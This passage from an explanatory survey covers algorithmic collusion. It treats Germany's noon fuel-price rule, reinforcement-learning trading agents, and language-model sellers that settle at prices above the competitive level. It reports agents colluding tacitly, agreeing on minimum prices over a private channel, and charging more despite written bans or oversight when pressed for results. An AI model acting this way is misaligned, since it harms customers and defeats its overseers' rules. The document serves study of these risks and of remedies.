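The rule also changes how long a price cut lasts. In the earlier example, both stations restored their prices after four hours, and the cut was profitable only if the rival took more than an hour to match it. Under the rule, if a station cuts its price at 1 p.m., neither station can raise its price until noon the next day. With the same hourly figures, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than five and three-quarter hours to match it, so a station has less reason to cut its price early in the afternoon. It has more reason to cut at 11 a.m., because both stations can raise their prices an hour later and the cut is profitable if the rival takes more than 15 minutes to match it.

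Actual prices followed a pattern that fits this example. *ADAC: Austria model makes refueling more expensive*, an article on the technology news site heise, describes an analysis by ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, of more than 14,000 stations in the first two and a half weeks of April. At noon, the price of Super E10, a common grade of petrol, jumped by about 9 cents a litre on average, and diesel by 10.5 cents. Prices then fell slowly to a low of 2.7 cents below the daily average just before the next noon. ADAC interprets the jump as a risk surcharge that oil companies remove only gradually. Stations may also cut prices in the late morning because more drivers have learned to buy then, so the daily pattern does not show which incentive matters most.

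### Petrol margins in April 2026

Jung and colleagues, from the research institute ZEW and universities in Düsseldorf and Giessen, were the first to evaluate the rule. They compared margins in the two weeks before 1 April with margins in the two weeks after. They calculated each station's margin as the pump price without taxes and fees, minus the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading region.

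Their main calculation can be written as

margin = station's usual level + weekday effect + β₁ × after + β₂ × trend + β₃ × (after × trend) + holiday effects

where "after" is 0 before the rule took effect and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ measures the sudden change in margins when the rule began, and β₃ measures any change in their trend. For petrol, β₁ was between 5.7 and 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which controls the researchers included. Six cents adds €3 to the cost of a 50-litre tank before tax. Day by day, the increase reached about 8 cents in the first week and then settled at just under 6.

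With all the controls, the 95% confidence interval for petrol runs from about 3.2 to 8.3 cents. The diesel estimate was 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −2.6 to 7.3. Because the diesel interval includes both zero and the petrol estimate, the data are compatible with no effect on diesel and with an effect as large as the one on petrol.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the rule began everywhere in Germany on the same day. Jung and colleagues therefore had no German stations without the rule to compare against, and had to assume that margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier course. Their 424,000 petrol observations come from only 29 days, and anything else that affected all stations on the same day could look like an effect of the rule.

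Other events may also have affected margins. The whole period fell within the Iran war, which had begun on 28 February and made wholesale prices volatile. Easter fell in the first week of the rule, when margins were highest, although the main calculation includes controls for public and school holidays. The law's new powers for the cartel office also took effect on 1 April. In ZEW's press release on the study, *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, Schildknecht says that petrol prices had adjusted to the war more slowly than diesel prices. Some of the increase in petrol margins might therefore have been a delayed adjustment that would have happened without the rule.

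The German government's account also differs from the study. The government reports that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April and peaked again on 8 April, but then fell sharply to about its level in late March. Jung and colleagues found petrol margins still almost 6 cents higher after the first week. The government gives no figures for this gap and does not separate petrol from diesel. The government and the study may also have used different wholesale prices. Jung and colleagues use a wholesale price from the Dutch and Belgian ports, so their margins would include any increase in what German wholesalers charged stations. The evidence that petrol margins rose at the start of April is reasonably good, but the evidence that the rise lasted is much weaker.

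The increase was largest at small and independent stations. Margins at the biggest brands rose about 0.8 cents less. ZEW suggests in its press release that large companies held back because they are more likely to attract competition authorities' attention. Petrol margins rose about 1.2 cents more in southern Germany than in the west. The study's introduction describes the effect in eastern Germany as weaker or absent, but in its detailed estimates the increase there is 0.7 to 0.9 cents larger than in the west.

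None of these comparisons separates stations that use pricing software from those that do not. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether the rule helped programs coordinate, or whether programs responded to it differently from human managers.

Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, and its effects there are no clearer. Jung and colleagues cite studies that found no definite effect on average prices, and a theoretical paper by Obradovits that explains how the rule could harm consumers. Austria publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, while Germany publishes them all. This difference could matter because a station in Austria has to be cheap to appear in the listings.

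### Compliance without lower prices

dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports an analysis by the consumer service Mehr-Tanken, which found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations raised prices outside the permitted time between 1 April and 11 May. They did so about 17,000 times in total, a small share of all price changes. Mehr-Tanken ignored increases between 11:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m. to allow for reporting delays.

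If every station had raised its prices once a day, there would have been about 625,000 increases in that period, or 1.9 million counting each of the three fuels separately. The 17,000 breaches equal 1% to 3% of those totals. Similarly, deviations made up less than 3% of all price changes in the government's figures for April, and well over 90% of them fell within half an hour of noon.

Even this simple rule caused measurement problems. The head of the independent stations' association told newspapers that a price change must pass through tills, payment terminals, price boards and pumps before it reaches the cartel office, and that a slow connection or a customer still refuelling can delay it. The authorities may then record a noon increase as a late one. Saxony-Anhalt had registered about 10,000 deviations by mid-July, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt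 massenhaft verletzt* (2026), and 151 of its 450 stations were involved in April alone.

Breaches on this scale are unlikely to explain an average increase of about 6 cents in petrol margins. Most stations obeyed the rule, and margins still rose, at least for a while. They could rise because the rule restricts when a station can raise its price but not how high the price can be. Two simulated sellers that both charge the monopoly price every day would never break the rule. A station that responds to every price cut within minutes would also comply, since it can lower its price at any time.

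Later assessments disagree partly because they measure different things. In July the cartel office reported in *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) that the rule had clearly reduced the number of price fluctuations. In September ADAC called for the rule to be abolished and complained of larger price swings over the day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). Both can be right, since prices now change less often but jump by more at noon. A temporary cut in fuel tax from 1 May makes it harder to measure the rule's effect on price levels after its first month.

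The independent stations also turned against the rule, even though small and independent stations had the largest estimated increase in margins. dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that about two thirds wanted to abolish it completely in a survey by their association. They may oppose the rule because it is troublesome to comply with, or because the early increase in margins did not last.

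By late September the Bundesrat was discussing whether to end the rule. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) notes that drivers now knew the best time to buy, but the lower prices many had hoped for had not come. The law requires the economics ministry to report on its effects after one year, in spring 2027. A longer record may show whether margins stayed high. To find out whether pricing programs contributed, the ministry would also need to know which stations use them.

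## Simulated trading agents that hold back from competing

Many traders on financial markets compete through the size of their orders, rather than by posting prices as petrol stations do, and would collude by placing smaller orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning agents that learned to do this without communicating.

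### Why informed traders limit their orders

In this market, a new asset trades in every round and pays out at the end of it. Informed traders, such as hedge funds with good forecasts, know the payout in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. Information-insensitive investors, as Dou and colleagues call them, compare the price only with the asset's usual value, so they sell when the price rises and buy when it falls, whatever the reason. A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, sets one price for everyone and takes on whatever position is left over. Buying raises the price because it may mean the asset is worth more and because the market maker wants to avoid a large position.

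Suppose the asset usually pays $100, but two informed traders know that this time it will pay $112. Each unit ordered raises the price by one cent, and the noise traders' orders happen to cancel out. If the informed traders order x₁ and x₂ units, the first earns

(12 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁

Even a fully competitive trader limits its order. If trader 2 orders 400 units and trader 1 orders 800, the price reaches $112 and neither trader earns anything. Trader 1 does best by also ordering 400, which takes the price to $108 and leaves each trader a profit of $4 a unit.

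| Situation | Trader 1's order | Trader 2's order | Price | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition | 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Highest joint profit | 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Trader 1 breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

The incentives are the same as in the two-firm pricing market, except that the agents collude by placing smaller orders instead of charging higher prices. But full collusion raises profits by only an eighth, compared with about half in the pricing market.

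In general, each informed trader's competitive order is D/((n + 1)λ), where D is the gap between the payout and its usual value, λ is the price change per unit ordered and n is the number of informed traders. To maximise their joint profit, each would instead order D/(2nλ).

### Strategies triggered by price moves

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with two Q-learning agents. Each agent observed the current payout, the previous payout and the previous price, but not its rival's orders. It chose from 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the joint-profit order to slightly above the competitive one. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs until no policy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds across their experiments.

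In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the average profit gain was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, this corresponds to each agent ordering 350 units. A profit gain of 0.75 is weak evidence by itself, because most of the available orders lay between the two benchmarks. Two agents choosing orders at random would reach about 0.68.

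The agents' responses to price moves are better evidence. Economists have long known that traders who cannot see each other's orders could still collude by watching the price. Once the payout of $112 is public, a price of $106 suggests that both traders held back, while $107.50 suggests that someone ordered 150 units too many. In a price-trigger strategy, both traders respond to the higher price by trading competitively for a while, which may make ordering too much unprofitable.

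The agents arrived at something similar by trial and error. Early in training they mostly traded at random, and large orders looked best. Against a rival that orders 350 units on average, an order of 400 earns $1,800 and an order of 300 only $1,650. As random choices became rarer, both agents placed large orders, earned less from them and lowered their estimates of what such orders would earn. Through occasional experiments, they then learned that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. Small orders led to another moderate price move, so the agents kept placing them. After a large price move, a large order remained the better choice because the rival was likely to place one too.

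Dou and colleagues tested the trained pairs by adding an unexpected noise order. The agents did not respond when it equalled 0.25% of an agent's usual order, perhaps because they saw prices rounded to 31 levels. Noise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made them trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the round after that. The agents were punishing price moves that neither of them had caused, as the theory predicts when traders can see only the price.

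In another test, the researchers forced one agent to place a larger order for a single round. That agent gained at its rival's expense, but in the next round both agents traded aggressively and both lost. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' observations and retrained them, the profit gain fell to zero. This is the strongest of the three results because it also rules out the list of order sizes as the cause of the high profits.

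Dou and colleagues describe the outcome as approximately a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no local deviation was worthwhile. A similar check on Q-learning sellers had missed longer plans that were highly profitable, so the punishment may be less effective than it looks. The simulated responses closely match those of the theoretical strategy, but the researchers chose the length, trigger and probability of its punishment to fit the simulations.

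Price-trigger collusion requires a price that reveals what the informed traders did. A $1.50 overshoot stands out if noise orders are typically around 10 units and move the price by ten cents, but not if they are around 500 units and move it by $5. Information-insensitive investors matter because they absorb most of the orders, which lets the market maker set prices mainly to balance supply and demand. With few of them, the market maker concentrates on inferring the payout from the orders it sees. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so their orders never stand out clearly from the noise. Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible in that case, however little noise there is.

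### Strategies dropped after bad luck

The agents' profits stayed above the competitive level even where price triggers could not work. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how the agents learn from chance outcomes.

Suppose both traders order 400 units and correctly estimate that this earns $1,600 on average, while an order of 300 would earn $1,500. After each round, they move their estimate for the order they placed 10% of the way towards the new result. In one round, noise traders buy 400 units, the price rises to $112 and both traders earn nothing. Their estimate for the larger order drops to $1,440, so both switch to 300.

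They now earn $1,800 on average, so their estimates for the small order rise. Against a rival that orders 300, the large order would earn $2,000, but neither trader learns this while it places only small orders. Their estimates for the large order stay at $1,440 until a random experiment changes them.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders had sold 400 units instead, each trader would have earned $3,200 and raised its estimate for the large order to $1,760. It would then have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Bad luck can also reduce the profit from small orders, but by less. Over time the agents therefore discard large orders more often than they should, as a trader with an excessive fear of risk would. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

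In noisy markets, an agent did not respond when the researchers forced its rival to trade more aggressively. The discount factor also made little difference there, whereas in quiet markets more patient agents earned more. As noise increased, the profit gain first fell in quiet markets, because prices became less useful for monitoring, and then rose in noisy ones, because the learning bias grew stronger. When there were few information-insensitive investors, only the learning bias produced the gain, whatever the level of noise. Increasing the number of informed agents generally lowered the profit gain under both mechanisms.

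A firm whose agent had discarded profitable orders would have a reason to improve its software. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argue that firms would choose not to, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would disappear. That argument assumes managers would foresee this outcome and restrain themselves, which the learning bias does not require.

### Who pays for the restraint

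The informed agents' gains come from different investors depending on the market. The table shows average profits per round in the simulations, where the market maker roughly broke even.

| Information-insensitive investors | Noise | Each informed agent | Information-insensitive investors' result | Noise traders' result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Many | Low | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many | High | 54 | −88 | −20 |
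| Many | Very high | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few | Moderate | 0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would also occur under competition, since informed traders always profit from what they know. In the low-noise market, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, so collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54 each agent earned. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou and Goldstein name noise traders as the main source of collusive profit in very noisy markets. The figures support this for the noisiest market, but at the noise level labelled "high", information-insensitive investors still lost more than noise traders did.

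Collusion also makes prices less accurate. If both traders in the example order 350 units instead of 400, the price ends at $107 instead of $108, which puts it $5 from the true value instead of $4. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much informed orders vary relative to noise orders, and the same change lowers that measure by 23%. They find lower informativeness, lower liquidity and larger pricing errors under both mechanisms.

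### A penalty for moving the price

The agents in this market place genuine orders that move the price towards the asset's true value, and they cancel none of them. The harm comes from the units they do not order. Byrd's penalty could target the orders a spoofer cancels, but a recogniser trained on abusive orders would have none to detect here.

A designer might instead charge agents for moving the price, since manipulation usually involves doing so. Dou and colleagues do not examine such a penalty, but its effect follows from their model. Suppose each agent loses reward equal to half its own effect on the price, multiplied by its order:

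reward = (12 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂)) × x₁ − ½ × 0.01 × x₁²

With this reward, two agents that each maximise only their current-round reward do best by ordering 300 units each, the order that maximises their joint trading profit. This requires no memory, threats or learning errors. The penalty lowers the reward used in training but costs the firms no money, and each firm's trading profit rises from $1,600 to $1,800. The penalty would therefore make the agents trade less, as collusion does. It also has the same form as the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues model as an imagined cost that grows with the square of how aggressively an agent trades.

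A penalty for trading too little would at least push traders toward competing, but it needs a benchmark for the competitive order size. An order of 300 units is collusive if two traders know that the asset will pay $112, but competitive if three traders know this or if two expect only $109. The designer would have to know how many informed rivals there were and what each knew when it placed its order. A hard minimum on order size would require the same information, and it would force traders with weak forecasts to act as if they were certain.

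Dou and colleagues warn against limiting the algorithms' memory or complexity. Such limits may prevent price-trigger strategies, as the test without past prices suggests, but they can also make the learning bias worse, so a rule that helps in a quiet market could do harm in a noisy one.

### Market makers that stop undercutting

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied learning agents that act as market makers. The agents compete by quoting prices to investors, who take the best quote. The competitive benchmark is the price at which a market maker just breaks even, given that some investors know more than it does.

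In HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), the three researchers report that their agents' quotes fell at first but then stalled, sometimes at almost twice the competitive price. The gap remained after about a million simulated trades, and the researchers estimate that closing it might take billions. The agents learned to charge more when the risk of selling too cheaply was higher. But they did not learn that undercutting was worthwhile, because the results of any one quote depended heavily on chance and the agents stopped experimenting too soon.

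Holding back in this way is much closer to over-pruning than to retaliation, and it can defeat a standard remedy. Regulators sometimes reduce the tick size, the smallest permitted step between prices, to make undercutting easier. In the simulations, a smaller tick sometimes widened the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, because the agents had more prices to choose from and tested each one less. Among Q-learning sellers in the two-firm pricing market, by contrast, a longer price list brought prices closer to the competitive level. Adding market makers did help, since each then had a clearer gain from undercutting.

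### Memory and the sale of large holdings

A fund that sells a large holding pushes the price down as it sells. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) simulated two agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over ten periods, starting at a price of $10. Both would do best if each sold 10 units per period. But each gains by selling before the other has pushed the price down, so when they compete, both sell faster. By the paper's formulas, a competitive agent sells about 19 units in the first period and only 4 in the last. It loses about $13.66 to price movements on a holding worth $1,000, compared with $13.00 under the cooperative schedule.

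Koulouris and Campajola varied what the agents could observe. Agents that had to commit to a complete schedule in advance reached the competitive outcome. Agents that saw the current price stayed close to that outcome, even when the researchers redesigned their neural networks to give the price more influence. When the agents could use the history of prices and of their own sales, in many of the ten runs both sold more slowly and lost less than the competitive amount, though still more than under the cooperative schedule. Training them six times as long did not bring their losses down to the cooperative level.

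Memory clearly made a difference, but the experiment does not establish that the agents used it to coordinate. The reward formula takes an agent's sale revenue, which already reflects both agents' effects on the price, and subtracts a penalty for the agent's own effect. Koulouris and Campajola treat maximising this reward as equivalent to minimising the cost of the sale. But if the formula is applied as written, two agents that merely competed would sell more slowly than the benchmark and lose about $13.24 each, which also lies between the competitive and cooperative amounts. Agents without memory had the same reward and did not reach that result, so memory may have helped the others solve the penalised problem more accurately.

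In another version of the market, each agent's sales had a temporary effect only on its own price. Agents that committed to a schedule in advance, and so could not respond to each other, also lost less than the competitive amount there. Koulouris and Campajola interpret this as a result of limited information. An outcome better than the competitive benchmark therefore does not prove that agents have learned to cooperate.

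### When both sides gain from a higher price

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, in which agents move the price too much. The model has a market maker, which decides how strongly trades move the price, and a market taker, which decides how much to trade. Each agent's reward is the change in the value of its cash and holdings at current prices.

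Suppose the maker and the taker each hold 100 shares, and the taker buys a few more from the maker, raising the price by ten cents. The trade takes place at the new price, so neither gains from the exchange, but each agent's original 100 shares are now worth $10 more. Foscari and colleagues prove that simple learning methods can lead both agents to keep pushing the price above the level that news alone would justify. Neither needs to threaten the other, because neither would gain by stopping.

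The effect depends on the agents' combined holdings of the asset being positive. In a prediction market, every bet on an event has a matching bet against it, so one side's gain is the other's loss and the shared incentive disappears. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and do not predict that real prices will rise without limit.

Here a penalty for moving the price would counter the problem, because the agents profit only by moving it. The same penalty would bring the informed traders in the earlier example closer to collusion. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up to the work of Dou and colleagues, adds another case of agents that trade too much, in which simulated agents that can plan ahead learn to inflate bubbles together and then sell. A designer would need to know whether to expect too much trading or too little before choosing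 even the direction of the penalty.

### Competition against a fixed rival

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) appear to contradict these results in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition without Collusion*. They first trained one market maker, agent A, alone in a market with difficult conditions, then fixed its policy and trained several rivals against it. One rival maximised its own profit, with a deduction for holding large positions. Another received the opposite of agent A's reward, so it gained whenever A lost. A third could shift between these two aims.

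The rival that gained from A's losses narrowed the average spread and took many of the orders. Training against a competitor also seems to have made the profit-seeking rival more competitive. When it was later tested alone in a market with fixed conditions, its average spread was 4.19, compared with 4.96 for agent A in the same test.

The design left little room for collusion. Agent A's policy was fixed, so it could not learn to reward or punish its rivals, and no agent could observe another's actions. One rival's reward also directly opposed cooperation. Wang and colleagues measure how similar the agents' quotes and positions are, which does not show where spreads lie between the competitive and monopoly levels. Their results support the view that rewards and training partners affect how hard agents compete, and do not contradict the studies in which profit-seeking agents learned together.

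### Whether to call it collusion

The press report *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) described the agents' conduct in the informed-trader study as price-fixing. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial commentator Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" itself and counted 322 variants of it in the study's 44 pages. Brown argues that to collude means to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the abstract says there was no "agreement, communication, or intent".

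Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead of intent. Traders collude if together they earn more than they would under competition, and if each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating from the shared behaviour. In the example, orders of 300 units meet both conditions and orders of 400 meet neither. The definition therefore separates collusion from an informed trader's ordinary caution, which is a normal part of how markets work.

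Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias. An agent that has wrongly ruled out large orders is making a mistake that costs it money and deters nobody. Dou and colleagues concede that this case "may not count as collusion" as Calvano and colleagues use the term, because they require a reward-punishment scheme. Dou and colleagues still call it collusion because the effects on profits and prices are much the same. The name makes no difference to other investors, but it matters for the remedy, because removing the ability to retaliate would not correct the mistake.

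### The lack of evidence from live markets

All of these results come from theory and simulations, and none shows that learning agents on a real exchange have held back from competing. Goldstein (2026) acknowledges in slides for a European Central Bank forum that data limitations hinder empirical analysis. There is some evidence that human traders have colluded. Dou and colleagues cite 1990s research by Christie and Schultz, who asked whether Nasdaq market makers had implicitly colluded by avoiding certain price quotes.

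Trading firms use reinforcement learning, and American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on it. According to Dou and colleagues, hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them, which makes the number of rounds needed less of an obstacle. But a price-trigger strategy learned against one simulated partner might fail against another firm's agent, as happened when researchers paired Q-learning sellers with sellers they had not trained with. The learning bias should carry over to other opponents more easily, because it does not depend on how a particular rival responds.

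A study of traders modelled on the one of German petrol stations would need to identify which orders came from learning agents and when each firm began using them. It would also need to establish what each firm knew about the asset's value when it placed its orders, because a small order may simply reflect a weak forecast.

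## Language models as sellers

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets and learns only from its reward, whereas a language model has done most of its learning before a merchant uses it. Its developer trained it first to predict text, including a great deal about prices and cartels, and then to give answers that people rate highly. The merchant writes instructions, called a prompt, and the model outputs a price. Past prices and profits can influence that output because the model receives them with the prompt, but they do not change the model itself.

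The merchant therefore has no reward formula from which to subtract a penalty. Even when Garra tested a penalty on language-model sellers, it was applied only by lowering the profit figures in the data they read. A ban on collusion would normally be a sentence in the prompt and could mention collusion by name, whereas a reward penalty has to use something measurable, such as a price.

### A few words in the prompt

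In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let OpenAI's GPT-4 set the prices for both sellers in the two-firm market. Each seller received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a program.

Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority, and two versions differed only in the instructions that followed. The "profit" prompt told the seller to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

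Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 rounds per run, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. With the profit prompt, sellers charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. The remark about undercutting gave the sellers no new information, since sellers with the profit prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a price below the competitor's would usually sell more.

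The sellers' notes suggest one reason for the high prices. Sellers with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the seller choose a price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

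Another prompt added a statement to the undercutting version that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Q-learning sellers charged less when they cared less about the future, but with this prompt the language models' average price stayed at 1.69, and their plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a larger effect from prompts that specified how patient each seller should be. Two patient sellers using a version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged almost exactly the competitive price.

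The original two prompts also had different effects on DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that Garra used. The high prices in Garra's experiment came from the profit prompt. With the undercutting prompt, the collusion index was −0.17, so prices fell below the competitive level. That prompt's remark about sales volume lowered prices more than Garra's warning about monitoring by a regulator, which was added to the profit prompt and still left six of seven runs above the competitive price.

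### Newer models

The problem persists with more capable models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79. The profit gain was about 43%, but it would have been almost 90% if both sellers had held their price at 1.79, so prices must have varied widely, either between runs or between the two sellers.

Sellers can reach collusive prices even when they start near the competitive price. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), sellers using a small reasoning model began with a price history within five cents of the competitive price and moved to collusive prices over 300 rounds.

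*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested what happens when a seller gets a new rival, using GPT-6-Luna in five two-firm markets. In three of them, both sellers settled fairly close to the monopoly price, and in the other two, prices stayed above it. The researchers then continued the three settled markets for ten more rounds with the original sellers, with one new seller, or with two. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original sellers, in 9 of 30 with one new seller, and in 1 of 30 with two.

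Q-learning sellers also lost their coordination when they were paired with unfamiliar sellers, but their prices fell to nearly the competitive level. The replacement GPT-6-Luna sellers started near the highest price that customers would pay according to the prompt, so replacing a seller raised prices. This pilot covered only a few markets, but it is a reason not to assume that breaking up a pair of sellers will help customers.

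### Four models in one market

Competing firms may well use models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied a version of the market with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their step-by-step reasoning to off or the lowest available level. The sellers could not communicate. Each saw the last 20 rounds and its own short notes, and was prompted to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of rivals' strategies.

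Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds and the number of runs in which prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
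| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because they mostly charged too much, and many customers bought nothing. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed that customers were paying more than a monopolist would have charged.

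Some Gemini sellers made a similar mistake. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and prices stayed there in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs. Each seller in those runs earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54 in that round, according to the demand formula. Yet the sellers described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

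Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee attributes much of the variation to opening prices. Claude sellers always opened at 2.50, lower than Gemini sellers did. Both models adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped, so markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differed significantly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one market's result.

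Keppo and colleagues found that larger differences between sellers kept prices lower. When a language model faced a Q-learning seller, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. When a larger language model faced a smaller one, prices ended 21% above that level, about the same as with two large models.

In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price up gained less than a rival. When two Gemini sellers met two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but the profit gain was 59% for Gemini and 87% for DeepSeek. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek did best, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude did slightly better than DeepSeek. A penalty on the highest price would therefore fall most heavily on a seller that gained relatively little from charging it.

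These high prices do not seem to depend on a strong threat of retaliation. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 sellers followed their rival's price changes only weakly. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower.

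### Sellers told not to collude

Keppo and colleagues tested the simplest form of the ban by instructing sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how. They ran GPT-5 mini in the two-firm market five times for each version of the prompt. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, above the monopoly price, without the instruction and 1.04 with it.

The instruction protected customers, but it did not produce ordinary competition. A price of 1.04 is barely above cost and 29% below the competitive price. If both sellers charge it, each earns about 0.02 per round, a tenth of the competitive profit. Short-sighted sellers charged almost the same price without any ban, so the instruction may just have led the model to set very low prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that regulators would struggle to check whether they had.

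*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a written ban on collusion in a different kind of market, where pairs of simulated firms decided how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in different goods. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs. Without any rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding anti-collusion rules to the prompt brought no reliable improvement. When a separate program checked the market results against published rules and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

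The choice of model probably does not explain the whole difference, because, according to Lee, GPT-5 mini also ran some of the firms in that experiment. The form of collusion may matter more. In a pricing game, a seller can follow a ban on collusion by lowering its price. But a firm that specialises in the goods it makes most cheaply may seem merely efficient, both to itself and to others, and a general ban does not specify how much specialisation is too much.

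Other instructions can also outweigh a ban. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied a market in which buyers and sellers both named prices and the sellers could chat with one another. Oversight made the sellers more hesitant to collude, but when an authority figure also pressed them for results, they charged significantly more.

### Agents with a private channel

Sellers that can message each other may collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which three to eight agents, with or without a private channel, sold goods that cost them all the same. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. A monitor could find that agreement in their messages without knowing the competitive price.

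Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too. This setup is closer to the two-firm market, but matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because competing sellers with the same costs can also end up at the same price. Anthropic does not report how far these prices were above the competitive level.

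### What a seller would need to know

A prompt can express a rule that a penalty on prices cannot. For example, it could instruct a seller to charge whatever would earn the most in the current round if its rival's price stayed the same as in the last round. Sellers that follow this rule move towards the competitive price, even though the rule does not specify it. If one seller in the two-firm market charges 1.925, the other replies with 1.66, the first then charges 1.55, the other charges 1.51, and their prices continue to fall towards the competitive price of 1.473. Unlike a price cap, the rule also leaves a seller free to undercut a high price.

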